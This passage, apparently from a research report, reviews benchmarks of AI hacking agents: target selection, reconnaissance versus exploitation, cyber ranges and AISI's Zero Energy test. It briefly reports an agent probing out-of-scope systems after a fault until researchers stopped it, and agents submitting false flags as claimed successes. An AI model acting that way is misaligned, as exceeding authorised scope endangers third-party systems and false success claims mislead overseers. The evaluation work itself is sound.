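The opposite result would be less informative because the flaw in B1 has the highest human pass rate in the set, at 87%. An agent might break into that host almost immediately and never need to decide what to do about the other two.

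### Results from later models

Shanghai AI Laboratory has since run the benchmark on newer models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in CAI, all available by the end of January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its "thinking" mode, scored 0.590 on single tasks and 0.370 on blended ones. GPT-5.2 scored 0.410 and 0.370.

The blended scores again fit a count of 19 flags, although the formula printed beside them divides by seven. Converted into counts, the results are:

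| Model | Single tasks solved, of 17 | Blended flags captured, of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-max | 6 | 5 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 6 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 6 | 1 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 4 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 0 |

Liu, Yu and colleagues repeat the claim that harmless hosts significantly degrade performance, again without separating the tasks that contain harmless hosts from those that don't. Yet for some models, the scores show that losses also occurred in tasks without harmless hosts. The five BN tasks contain 15 of the 17 single-task flaws, each exactly once. MiniMax-M2.1, for example, solved six single tasks, so at least four of the flaws it solved are among those 15. It captured at most one flag in the BN tasks, so it failed there on at least three flaws that it had solved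 in single tasks, even though no harmless hosts were present.

The same reasoning gives at least three such losses for Gemini 3 Pro and at least 11 across all ten models, though the true numbers are probably higher. Both minimums are based on the assumption that the laboratory did not change the contents of the blended tasks between the two studies.

The table also shows that blended tasks measure something that single tasks miss. Qwen3-max, Doubao Seed 1.8 and MiniMax-M2.1 each solved six single tasks, but Qwen3-max and Doubao Seed 1.8 captured five blended flags and MiniMax-M2.1 captured one. The difference could come from how well each model chooses targets, divides its time or keeps track of a long run. Recognising harmless hosts can explain only part of the difference, because most of the flags are in tasks without such hosts.

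The results suggest that success against a single target is a moderately good predictor of success in a more realistic environment, although Liu, Yu and colleagues call it a poor one. Across the ten models, the correlation between single and blended scores is about 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It is still about 0.69 without Grok 4, which did badly on both.

The agent's instructions may also have affected the scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues told it to propose a new strategy whenever it was stuck and never to stop. This is reasonable advice on a vulnerable host, but it encourages the agent to persist too long on a harmless one, unless the new strategy is to try another host.

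The instructions also gave finding a flag as an example of a completed task. An agent that took this literally would stop at its first flag, although six of the seven blended tasks contain three. If it found one flag in every task, and only its best attempt counted, it would capture 7 of 19. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each captured exactly seven. This may be a coincidence, and a record of which flags they captured would settle it. Either way, an agent that stops early could miss more than half the flags without attacking a harmless host.

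Some of the report's text does not match its scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues write that no model solved a defended task, but their table lists scores of 0.333, or one task in three, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. They also name Seed-OSS-36B as the weakest model, although Kimi K2 and Grok 4 have lower totals. Parts of the text may describe an earlier set of results. The claim about harmless hosts closely follows the 2025 claim, so it may not be based on a new analysis either.

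The two tables of scores are a poor measure of progress because the 2025 models ran in PACEagent and the later ones in CAI. A fairer comparison uses CAI for both models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about four single tasks and captured about four blended flags, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved ten tasks and captured seven flags. Some of that gain may come from the tools, since Liu, Yu and colleagues connected CAI to Burp Suite, and Liu and colleagues had credited such connections with part of PACEagent's advantage. The gap between single and blended tasks, which had almost vanished with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in CAI, was wide again with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

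## Tests that separate finding a target from exploiting it

An agent that misses a flag in PACEbench gets the same score whether it overlooked the vulnerable host or attacked that host and failed to break in. In a *search failure*, the agent never identifies the weakness it needs, while in an *exploitation failure* it identifies the weakness but can't use it.

Suppose an agent finds a weakness with probability r and exploits a weakness it has found with probability e. Then

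end-to-end success = r × e.

An agent that scores 30% could be finding every weakness and exploiting 30% of them, or finding 30% of them and exploiting every one it finds. The second agent is more worrying, because anyone who gave it a list of weaknesses would more than triple its score.

Researchers can separate r from e by giving the agent the correct result of the search and measuring how much more often it succeeds. Search on a mixed network has two parts, choosing a host and finding the weakness on it. Most tests of this kind name the host from the start, so they measure only the second part.

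### Telling the agent what the flaw is

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, tested open-source hacking agents on 70 testbeds, each a container running web software with a known flaw. The agent first had to name the flaw by its CVE number. If it failed, the researchers told it the right number before the attack, so every attack began with the right flaw identified.

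Yu and colleagues also repeated the test with a knowledge base, a library of example attacks known to work. Their abstract contrasts a success rate of up to 90% at exploitation with about 50% at reconnaissance. But the 90% comes from an agent with the library, and the 50% from agents without it. The table gives all the rates for the 50 testbeds on which five agents ran, each using Gemini 3 Pro:

| Agent | Named the flaw, no library | Exploited it, no library | Named the flaw, with library | Exploited it, with library |
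|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 54% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 58% | 58% | 86% | 80% |
| RedAmon | 56% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
| Decepticon | 48% | 48% | 88% | 70% |
| NeuroSploit | 52% | 54% | 84% | 62% |

Without the library, the agents averaged 54% at naming the flaw and 57% at exploiting it. With the library, they averaged 87% and 75%, so exploitation became the weaker stage. The large gap reported in the abstract comes mostly from the library.

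The library may also help less on a real network. If it covers little beyond the flaws under test, it gives the agent a shortlist of possible answers.

The study's most useful number is a count of 51 cases, all without the library, in which an agent failed to name the flaw but exploited it once told. If these cases come from the comparison of five agents, as the context suggests, the 250 attempts divide like this:

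| | Exploited the flaw | Failed to exploit it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent named the flaw itself | 91 | 43 | 134 |
| Researchers supplied the flaw | 51 | 65 | 116 |
| Total | 142 | 108 | 250 |

On these figures, the agents would have succeeded in 36% of attempts without help, and telling them the flaw raised that to 57%. An end-to-end test would have recorded the other 159 unaided attempts as identical failures, but 51 of them needed only a better search, 43 needed only better exploitation, and 65 needed both. Only the 51 and the totals come from the study, and the other counts are calculated by subtraction.

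The agents exploited 68% of the flaws they had identified on their own but only 44% of those they had to be told about. Flaws that are harder to find apparently tend to be harder to exploit too. An agent that got better at searching would therefore probably exploit a smaller share of the additional flaws it found.

Some of the 116 search failures may not be real. An agent can notice that a login page is badly configured and break in without knowing any CVE number, but Yu and colleagues would still count this as a reconnaissance failure. Their measure also doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so an agent that named ten flaws, one of them correct, would score as well as an agent that named only the correct one.

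An agent can identify more flaws yet exploit fewer of them. When Yu and colleagues switched CyberStrikeAI from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5, with the library and all 70 testbeds, it identified 61 flaws instead of 59 but exploited 45 instead of 54. They suggest that GPT-5 lost focus when reading long error messages. Chance could explain some of the drop.

Other studies disagree about which stage matters more, probably because their targets differ. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), telling agents which web addresses were vulnerable raised success by 12.12%, while further hints added only 3.33%. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested exploitation alone, using known bugs. Eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and crashed the program, but only GPT-5.5 escaped the program's sandbox and took control of its execution, and only on one bug.

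### Scoring each stage

Yu and colleagues divide an attack into two parts. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides it into six stages and scores models on five. It omits the initial collection of information about the target, because standard tools do this by a fixed procedure.

Their benchmark has 346 tasks in 12 scenarios, each built around a vulnerable web application. Human experts worked out the correct answer at each stage. A model receives the experts' answer to the previous stage, so an early mistake can't spoil its later scores. The table shows the average for nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7:

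| Stage | What the model has to do | Average score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | List weaknesses that might affect the target | 0.29 | Overlap with the experts' list |
| Filtering | Remove those that don't apply to this target | 0.55 | Overlap with the experts' list |
| Choosing | Rank the remaining weaknesses by priority | 0.25 | Correlation with the experts' ranking |
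| Exploiting | Write an attack that works | 0.26 | Share of attacks that worked |
| Repairing | Fix an attack that doesn't run | 0.60 | Share of attacks repaired |

Overlap is the number of weaknesses on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the experts and the model each listed ten weaknesses and agreed on seven, the overlap would be 7/13, or 0.54.

The stages use different measures, so the scores don't show which stage is hardest. A rank correlation of 0.25, for example, can't be compared with a 26% success rate. Comparing models within a stage is safer, and it shows differences that an end-to-end score would hide. Claude 3.7 had the best scores for gathering (0.41) and filtering (0.78), but tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo for the worst score at writing a working attack (0.11).

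Models produced many false leads during gathering, especially for weaknesses without a CVE number. The experts found 83 such weaknesses across the 12 scenarios. The average model listed about 105, of which only about 12 were on the experts' list. Models also tended to search for flaws in a well-known framework and overlook the less familiar application built on it, even when that application had serious published flaws.

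Filtering is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether a model can tell vulnerable hosts from harmless ones. A model has to notice, for example, that a flaw affects only older versions of the target's software, as an agent would with the patched wiki in the five-machine example. About half the filtering errors came from misreading version ranges. Some models judged that version 5.0.20 fell outside the range 5.0.0 to 5.0.23 when the range was written in mathematical symbols, but got it right when it was written in words. On a mixed network, the same mistake could lead an agent to skip a vulnerable host or attack a patched one.

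Yang and colleagues then joined the stages into a single pipeline. They ran it on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, three times in each scenario, and supplied correct answers for more and more of the stages:

| Stages with correct answers supplied | Attacks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Gathering | 50% |
| Gathering and filtering | 53% |
| Gathering, filtering and choosing | 67% |

This experiment is more informative than the separate scores because every row uses the same measure. Yang and colleagues emphasise the 14 points gained by supplying the choice of attack, but supplying the list of weaknesses added 19. Filtering added only three, perhaps because the experts' list contained few false leads to remove. It might have added more if the pipeline had used GPT-4o's own list.

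A third of the attacks failed even with all three answers supplied. Those were exploitation failures, because the pipeline had the right weaknesses in the right order. The 31% in the first row overstates what GPT-4o could do alone, because every run began with correct information about the target system.

These percentages are uncertain. For the run with gathering supplied, Yang and colleagues report five scenarios solved in all three attempts and five more solved in at least one. That makes at least 20 successes in 36 attempts, or 56%, but the reported rate is 50%. The next two rows have the same problem. All three rates may be several points too low, though correcting them probably wouldn't change the order of the rows.

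PentestGPT, an early penetration-testing assistant, completed 39% of attacks when human experts worked with it, more than the pipeline did. Without human help, existing tools did no better than the pipeline. An automated version of PentestGPT matched it at 31%, while VulnBot completed 6% and another agent, PentestAgent, completed 3%. In one scenario, the attack depended on a web address that appeared only in a page's source code. The pipeline found the address while gathering weaknesses, PentestGPT found it after many unrelated attempts, and PentestAgent never found it.

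Agents also struggled with that kind of clue in DeepRed, a benchmark from *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* by Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026). In each of ten challenges, the researchers gave ten models the address of a single vulnerable machine and awarded partial credit for reaching checkpoints. The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reached 35% of the checkpoints. The average across all models ranged from 24.6% on the easiest challenge to 10.1% on the hardest, which involved searching for hidden directories. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that agents do worst when discovery doesn't follow a familiar pattern.

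This is plausible, but ten challenges are too few to rule out other differences between them. The checkpoints also follow a fixed order, so an agent that misses an early clue cannot earn credit for the later exploitation, even if it could have done it easily. Partial credit shows how far an agent got, but the testers would have to supply the missing clue to learn what it could have done next.

### Forty targets at once

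*CyberExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) ran 40 vulnerable web services from hacking competitions, each with one flag, at the same time on one virtual machine. The researchers later renamed the benchmark CTFExplorer. A design diagram shows harmless websites mixed in as noise, but the text describes only the 40 vulnerable services, and the detailed analysis covers 40 targets. The published results therefore don't show how agents treat harmless websites.

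The surrounding software, rather than the agents, makes most of the decisions about how to divide effort among the many open targets. After an initial scan, it queues every open port and assigns each one a separate team of agents. In the standard setup, a team runs up to seven agents in turn, each with a $0.30 budget that it can extend up to four times. The team stops when it finds a flag or reaches its limits, or when the software declares a dead end because repeated attempts have found nothing serious.

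An agent in this test never has to leave one service to try another, and money wasted on one target doesn't reduce the amount available for the rest. In PACEbench, by contrast, Liu and colleagues gave the agent one step limit for all its hosts, so each step wasted on one host left fewer for the others.

In the February results, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro found the most correct flags and Qwen 3 the fewest. A revised version, with a slightly different set of models, puts Gemini 3 Pro well ahead on a measure of how often exploring a target led to a correct result. It scored 64.5%, compared with about 12% to 22% for the other five. The models also worked in very different ways:

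| Model | Average rounds | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40 | $5.16 | 13 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 114 | $5.10 | 18 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 116 | $2.01 | 44 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 230 | $4.16 | 27 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 315 | $3.71 | 40 minutes |
| Qwen 3.5 | 346 | $2.05 | 19 minutes |

A round is one exchange between the agent and its tools. Gemini 3 Pro used about eight times as many rounds as Claude Opus 4.5 but cost less. The number of rounds alone doesn't explain Gemini's lead, since Qwen 3.5 used even more and did much worse.

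To see how long agents pursue wrong ideas, Rani and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 with three different budgets:

| Model | Starting budget per agent | Most agents per target | Targets solved, of 40 | Agents per solved target | Agents per unsolved target | Share of agents spent on unsolved targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $0.15 | 10 | 25 | 1.2 | 8.1 | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.30 | 7 | 22 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 74% |
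| GPT-5.2 | $1.00 | 4 | 24 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.15 | 10 | 10 | 1.7 | 9.3 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.30 | 7 | 10 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.00 | 4 | 15 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 80% |

Most successes came from the first or second agent, and most of the effort went into targets that no agent solved. Rani and colleagues conclude that the systems respond to uncertainty by adding agents instead of correcting their earlier ideas.

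However, the design guarantees part of this pattern. A team stops as soon as it finds a flag, so teams will almost always use more agents on unsolved targets, even if every agent reasons well. Continuing could also succeed, since all the services were vulnerable. On one target, the sixth GPT-5.2 agent captured the flag after five had failed, at a total cost of about $4.

The counts of solved targets are doubtful too. GPT-5.2 solved between 55% and 63% of targets in this experiment, but it is one of the five models that scored at most about 22% in the revised main results. It also did far better here than Claude Opus 4.5, which had been near the top for correct flags in February. Perhaps the software marks a target as solved when an agent submits any string as a flag, correct or not. If so, some of these successes are the kind of false claim that Peng and colleagues found in most of the systems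 they tested.

Rani and colleagues also built two challenges in which the agent has to break into a public service before it can discover a hidden one behind it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro captured two of the five flags, and the other four models captured one each. No model submitted a wrong flag. The score alone again doesn't distinguish an agent that overlooked the hidden service from one that found it but failed to break in.

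### When every target is vulnerable

None of these tests credits an agent for correctly leaving a host alone. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to solve between 25 and 30 of the 40 services, and each counted against it. If those services had been harmless, its only mistake would have been spending so long on them before giving up.

These studies include no harmless hosts, so they also can't measure f, the share of harmless hosts that an agent mistakes for vulnerable ones. Suppose two agents each recognise 90% of vulnerable hosts, but the first also flags 2% of harmless hosts and the second flags 90%. They would get the same score on Rani and colleagues' 40 services. On the earlier example network of 1,000 hosts, the first would pursue about 20 false leads and the second about 890.

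Based on Rani and colleagues' figures, a false lead may also cost much more than the $0.50 assumed in that example. With the $0.30 budget, GPT-5.2 cost an average of $1.40 per target and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $4.52. If harmless hosts cost the same, 20 false leads would cost $28 with GPT-5.2 and about $90 with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with $10 in the example. The true cost could be higher, because harmless hosts have no flag to end the attempt, or lower, if the software recognised dead ends sooner.

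To measure directly how well an agent chooses a host, researchers would need to run it on a mixed network and, in only some runs, tell it which host is vulnerable. Yu et al. and Yang et al. instead give the agent information about the weakness. Their results show that many failures begin with a poor search of a single host, and on a mixed network the agent would also have to choose which host to search.

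One agent in the DeepRed study did choose its own targets, but only by accident. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had given it the address of one machine to attack. When that machine shut down during a run, a fault left the agent running, and it scanned the local network and probed other, out-of-scope systems until the researchers stopped it.

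## Tests in simulated company networks

In most of the tests described so far, the agent can reach every target from the start. A company network is different because its owner divides it into segments and lets traffic pass between them only through certain machines. An outsider may be able to reach only the public website. To get further, the attacker has to break into the website's host and launch the next attack from there. Security specialists call the first captured machine a foothold and the spread from one internal machine to another lateral movement.

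Testers recreate company networks in cyber ranges. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) describes how AISI moved from public capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges to its own ranges, which have several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. AISI made the change because CTFs were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

The network's layout also affects whether a host is harmless. One attack route in *AgentCyberRange* runs through a company wiki, a code repository and a third application. The agent breaks into the wiki through a software flaw and finds a login for the repository there. It can then sign in as an employee would, without exploiting a flaw in the repository, and read code that reveals a weakness in the third application. An agent that judged the repository by its software alone would be right to rank it near the bottom of its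 list, but the repository is probably the best target on the network once the agent has the login.

An agent in a range therefore has to keep revising its shortlist. The earlier cost formula fits a range badly, because it sorts hosts only once and because a failure at one host in a range puts every host behind it out of reach. Suppose m hosts stand in a line, and the agent gets past each one it reaches with probability q. On average,

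share of hosts captured = (q + q² + … + q^m) / m.

With six hosts, the agent captures 34% of them if q is 70% and 49% if q is 80%, so a modest improvement at each host produces a larger improvement in the score. A false lead that uses up the budget also lowers the score far more at the first host than at the last.

### Two agents on an exercise network

Incalmo, an AI system for attacking networks of several hosts, appeared in 2025 with a benchmark called MHBench. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Incalmo uses a set of actions that people selected by hand. A fixed set probably prevents some technical mistakes by the model, but the system can't use a weakness that the set doesn't cover. Tung and colleagues found no other multi-host benchmark, and MHBench was not yet public, so they tested agents on a network of their own.

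That network came from CIDeX 2025, a large exercise in which human defenders practise against staged attacks. Experts had spent up to 30 person-months designing two attack paths for it. Tung and colleagues, who work for Singapore's armed forces, wanted to know whether existing agents could do the job. The network's four compartments held 46 hosts: 11 servers, 30 Windows client machines and 5 network appliances. The account of the trial doesn't give the share of hosts with an exploitable weakness, so we can't estimate how many false leads a perfect attacker would have met.

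The two agents were Cochise, which specialises in attacks on several hosts, and OpenHands, a general coding agent. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent ran three times, and infrastructure problems ended the runs after 2 to 5.5 hours.

| Stage | Cochise | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hosts, services and possible flaws | Succeeded in all runs | Succeeded in all runs |
| Breaking into a first host | Failed in all runs | Succeeded in all runs |
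| Making use of that host | Never attempted | Failed in all runs |
| Moving to a second host | Never attempted | Never attempted |

Cochise failed largely because it chose the wrong targets. In every run it focused on flaws in the web server that could at best leak information, and it neglected other hosts that might have let it run commands. It also rejected at least one attack without trying it because the version number didn't match. Tung and colleagues write that skilled testers usually try an uncertain attack quickly and move on if it yields little.

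That advice is easy to take too far. On a patched host, the version number is the best evidence an agent has. Tung and colleagues also say only that the rejected attack might have worked. But Cochise had hours left and no better lead, so it had little to lose by trying the attack once.

OpenHands struggled instead with its connection to the captured host, which failed eight times over the three runs. Each time, it repeated the break-in and resumed exploring without first setting up a more stable connection. It also scanned only one internal segment, so it may never have seen most of the 30 client machines. If so, harmless hosts are unlikely to have distracted it.

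Both agents used the same model, so the difference at the first break-in probably came from the software around it, as with PACEagent and CAI. Six runs on one network are too few to show much more. Tung and colleagues also relied on their own expertise to judge the agents' decisions, in a study that also presents their own system.

That system, AEGIS, has administrator access to every host. It lists the installed software, tries each attack separately from a machine in the same compartment as the target, and then searches for a route made up of attacks that worked. Questionnaire respondents rated its attack paths about as highly as human-designed ones on measures such as believability and challenge. The network therefore contained routes to find, but AEGIS started with information that no outside attacker has, and it could ask a human operator to play the victim in steps such as opening an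 email attachment. Its success doesn't show how far Cochise or OpenHands would have got with better target selection alone.

### Eight ranges with mostly harmless hosts

*AgentCyberRange*, which researchers at Fudan University released in June 2026, is much larger and states how many hosts matter. Its eight ranges contain 156 internal hosts, of which 43 are on an intended attack route:

| Range | Segments | Hosts | On the route | Other hosts | Share on the route |
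|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 24% |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 33% |
| 3 | 6 | 23 | 6 | 17 | 26% |
| 4 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| 6 | 3 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 7 | 4 | 18 | 3 | 15 | 17% |
| 8 | 4 | 19 | 6 | 13 | 32% |
| All | 39 | 156 | 43 | 113 | 28% |

The share of hosts on the route only roughly matches the share that are vulnerable, since an agent may enter some of those hosts with a stolen login. The Fudan researchers label the other 113 hosts "decoys" in their table but elsewhere describe them as "decoy or supporting services". In this report's terms, most are probably harmless hosts and some are honeypots, but the researchers don't give a breakdown.

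An agent starts with the addresses of one or more entry points and tries to capture as many hosts as it can within 500 steps and two hours. To prove a capture, it writes a marker file on the host, and an automatic checker looks for the file. This method rules out the made-up flags that agents submitted in other tests.

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did best of six models. Over three attempts, it captured an average of 31.7% of the hosts it was supposed to capture, which were only some of the 156 in total. The single-attempt scores all match whole numbers out of 41, which suggests that there were 41 target hosts. If so, GPT-5.5 captured an average of 13 per attempt, and 18 were captured in at least one of the three attempts.

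The best agents captured nearly everything in some ranges but got no further than the entry point in others. Results also varied between attempts on the same range. GPT-5.5 failed to break into a vulnerable message server with a ready-made attack in one attempt, but got in with an attack it wrote itself in another. An observer who saw only the failed attempt might reasonably have taken the server for a harmless host.

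The time limit may have lowered some models' scores. GLM-5.1's runs lasted an average of 111 of the 120 minutes allowed, and Kimi 2.6's lasted 104, so many of them probably ended because time ran out. A model with a slow provider would then score worse than one with a fast provider, even if it chose its targets equally well.

### Wasted steps and honeypots

*AgentCyberRange* reports that agents spent many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness, which slowed their attacks significantly. Among the tests covered so far, this is the most direct observation of harmless hosts slowing an agent down. However, it comes from a selection of failed runs, and the paper gives no count of the steps.

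The agents were instructed to identify the exploitable entry point, not to spend as much effort on hardened or decoy hosts, and to keep moving. So if agents persisted too long, it wasn't because they assumed every host was vulnerable.

GPT-5.5 chose targets quite well in one run that the researchers traced in detail. It dismissed several unproductive services at the edge of the network, including an empty data store, before it found a way in. It then moved through three segments but never obtained the login it needed for the final host.

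Agents made a similar mistake on the route through the wiki and the code repository. They broke into the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they missed the login that led to the repository. None of the six models completed this route without hints. The Fudan researchers then tried PentestGPT-V2, which Deng and colleagues had built to estimate how promising each line of attack is, and it failed too. This was a harsh test, because they chose a case that every other agent had already failed. But it suggests that ranking targets well is of limited use to an agent that overlooks what is on the machines it has already broken into.

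The evidence on honeypots is less detailed. *AgentCyberRange* reports that agents "repeatedly trigger honeypot services" and leave warnings in the logs, but it gives no count or rate. It also doesn't state how many honeypots there were, so we can't tell whether agents triggered most of them or kept returning to one.

Even a high count would be hard to interpret, because an agent that probes every host it can reach will touch every honeypot, whether or not the bait attracts it. To show that agents lack suspicion, a study would have to find that they attack honeypots more often than harmless hosts that are equally easy to reach. The instructions also encouraged agents to work aggressively, and the score counted only captured hosts, so touching a honeypot carried no penalty unless it provoked a defence. Some ranges had defences, such as an AI defender that responded to noisy scans or repeated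 failed logins.

### What the gain from hints measures

The Fudan researchers repeated the test with two levels of hints. The first gave the agent a map of the network, with its segments and the machines that connect them. The second added details of the weaknesses themselves, such as the CVE number of a flaw and the address of the affected host, or the place where a password had leaked. The table shows the average share of hosts captured:

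| Model | Entry point only | With a network map | With weaknesses as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |
| Average | 14.8% | 13.9% | 23.0% |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 leave out 12 runs in which it refused to continue for safety reasons.

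The map made almost no difference, so locating hosts was apparently not what held these agents back. An agent can work out much of the map by scanning from a captured host, and it still has to break into the connecting machines before it can use the rest. The map also doesn't show which hosts are vulnerable.

Details of the weaknesses helped every model, and raised GPT-5.5's score by about 15 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from knowing which machines to ignore, but the hint also identifies the flaw on each vulnerable host and sometimes the location of a password. That information would help an agent even on a network with no harmless hosts, so the gain doesn't measure how much harmless hosts lower scores.

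Finding a flaw is difficult even when the agent has only one host to attack. In the same benchmark's separate web tasks, where the agent faces a single application, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the start page but only 11% of those six away. The internal-network tasks have no equivalent of the web hint that named only the vulnerable addresses, so no one can separate the benefit of knowing where to attack from the benefit of knowing how.

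The layout of the ranges also magnifies the gain. If six hosts stood in a line, raising GPT-5.5's chance of getting past each one from about 68% to 78% would be enough to lift its score from 31.7% to 46.3%. The real ranges are less regular, but a hint that gets the model into one early host can still add several later ones to its score.

Hints also save steps, which the agent can use for exploitation. Some of the gain could therefore come from these extra steps, and it might shrink if the limits were higher than 500 steps and two hours.

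The remaining failure rate also measures more than exploitation. With full hints, GPT-5.5 captured 28 of the 41 hosts at least once in three attempts, up from 18. The other 13 may have been too hard to exploit, or they may have been behind a host the agent never got past.

With only three attempts per range, luck also affects the scores. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by more than four points when it received the map, although the map is very unlikely to have made the task harder. GPT-5.5's 15-point gain is probably real, since all six models improved, but its exact size is uncertain.

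### From a planted route to none

GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and newer models have since done much better in ranges that AISI built. The first of these, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and, according to a summary on daily.dev, got through 22 of the 32 steps on average. Tech Jack Solutions later reported about 6 successes in 10 for Mythos and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5, but could not confirm either figure with AISI.

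Completion rate is a harsh measure on a route this long. If every step were equally difficult and independent, an agent that succeeded at each one 96% of the time would finish only about 30% of its runs. The number of steps completed is more informative, but like any score on a chain of steps, it doesn't measure ability on the steps after the agent gets stuck. In another range, for example, AISI found that Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT sections, so the result doesn't show how it would have handled anything after them.

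AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access to the network. The Last Ones range also had a planted route through its network. An agent in such a range can assume that a way through exists somewhere, even though it can't assume that any particular host is vulnerable, so it never has to consider giving up on the whole network.

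AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes its next major test, a range with stronger security controls and no planted route in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

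Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes three separate Windows environments, for corporate work, management and research. The agent started on a machine with network access but no login. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research environment and gave it no further guidance.

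| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

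GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may fail sometimes. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. Even so, the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs all took longer than the two-hour limit in *AgentCyberRange*, so some of the failures there, and perhaps in the trial by Tung and colleagues, might have become successes with more time. But if AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a similar budget, its failures show that more time isn't always enough.

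Zero Energy is closer to a real attack than the other ranges are, because a real attacker has no guarantee that a way in exists. Help Net Security quotes AISI's technical report on how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Both Astra models could evidently find a weakness that the testers had not prepared.

The same design makes the agents' judgement harder to measure. AISI planted no weaknesses, so it had no list of vulnerable and harmless hosts for counting false leads. An agent that followed twenty false leads and one that followed two would both count as successes.

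### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

The most important caveat for target selection is that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first capturing an outward-facing host. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise", although the models still had no login. The models could therefore skip choosing an exposed host and breaking into it, the step at which Cochise failed. AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network.

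Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no people or AI systems responding to alerts. Their absence helps a slow attack more than a fast one. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing the attack in any given hour, a run of 15.4 hours would escape notice 45% of the time and one of 42.6 hours only 11% of the time. The 5% is invented, but the example shows how two models with perfect scores could perform very differently against a defended network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who likewise cautions that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

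AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so public users could not expect the same results. The simulation's software lacked the latest patches, and AISI disabled a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. But according to Help Net Security, AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the results.

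Finally, the network was small and had none of the old machines, cloud services and real users that an ordinary company has. More hosts would have raised the cost, though perhaps not by much. At the prices in Rani and colleagues' test, 20 false leads would cost between $28 and $90, or roughly 17% to 54% of GPT-6.2 Astra's median bill. False leads on well-defended hosts could cost more, since the models might spend hours on each one.

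Extra machines can also help an attacker, because a server that nobody has patched for years may well be the easiest one to break into. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A larger and messier version of Zero Energy could be easier to attack if the added machines were unpatched.

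## Tests with decoys

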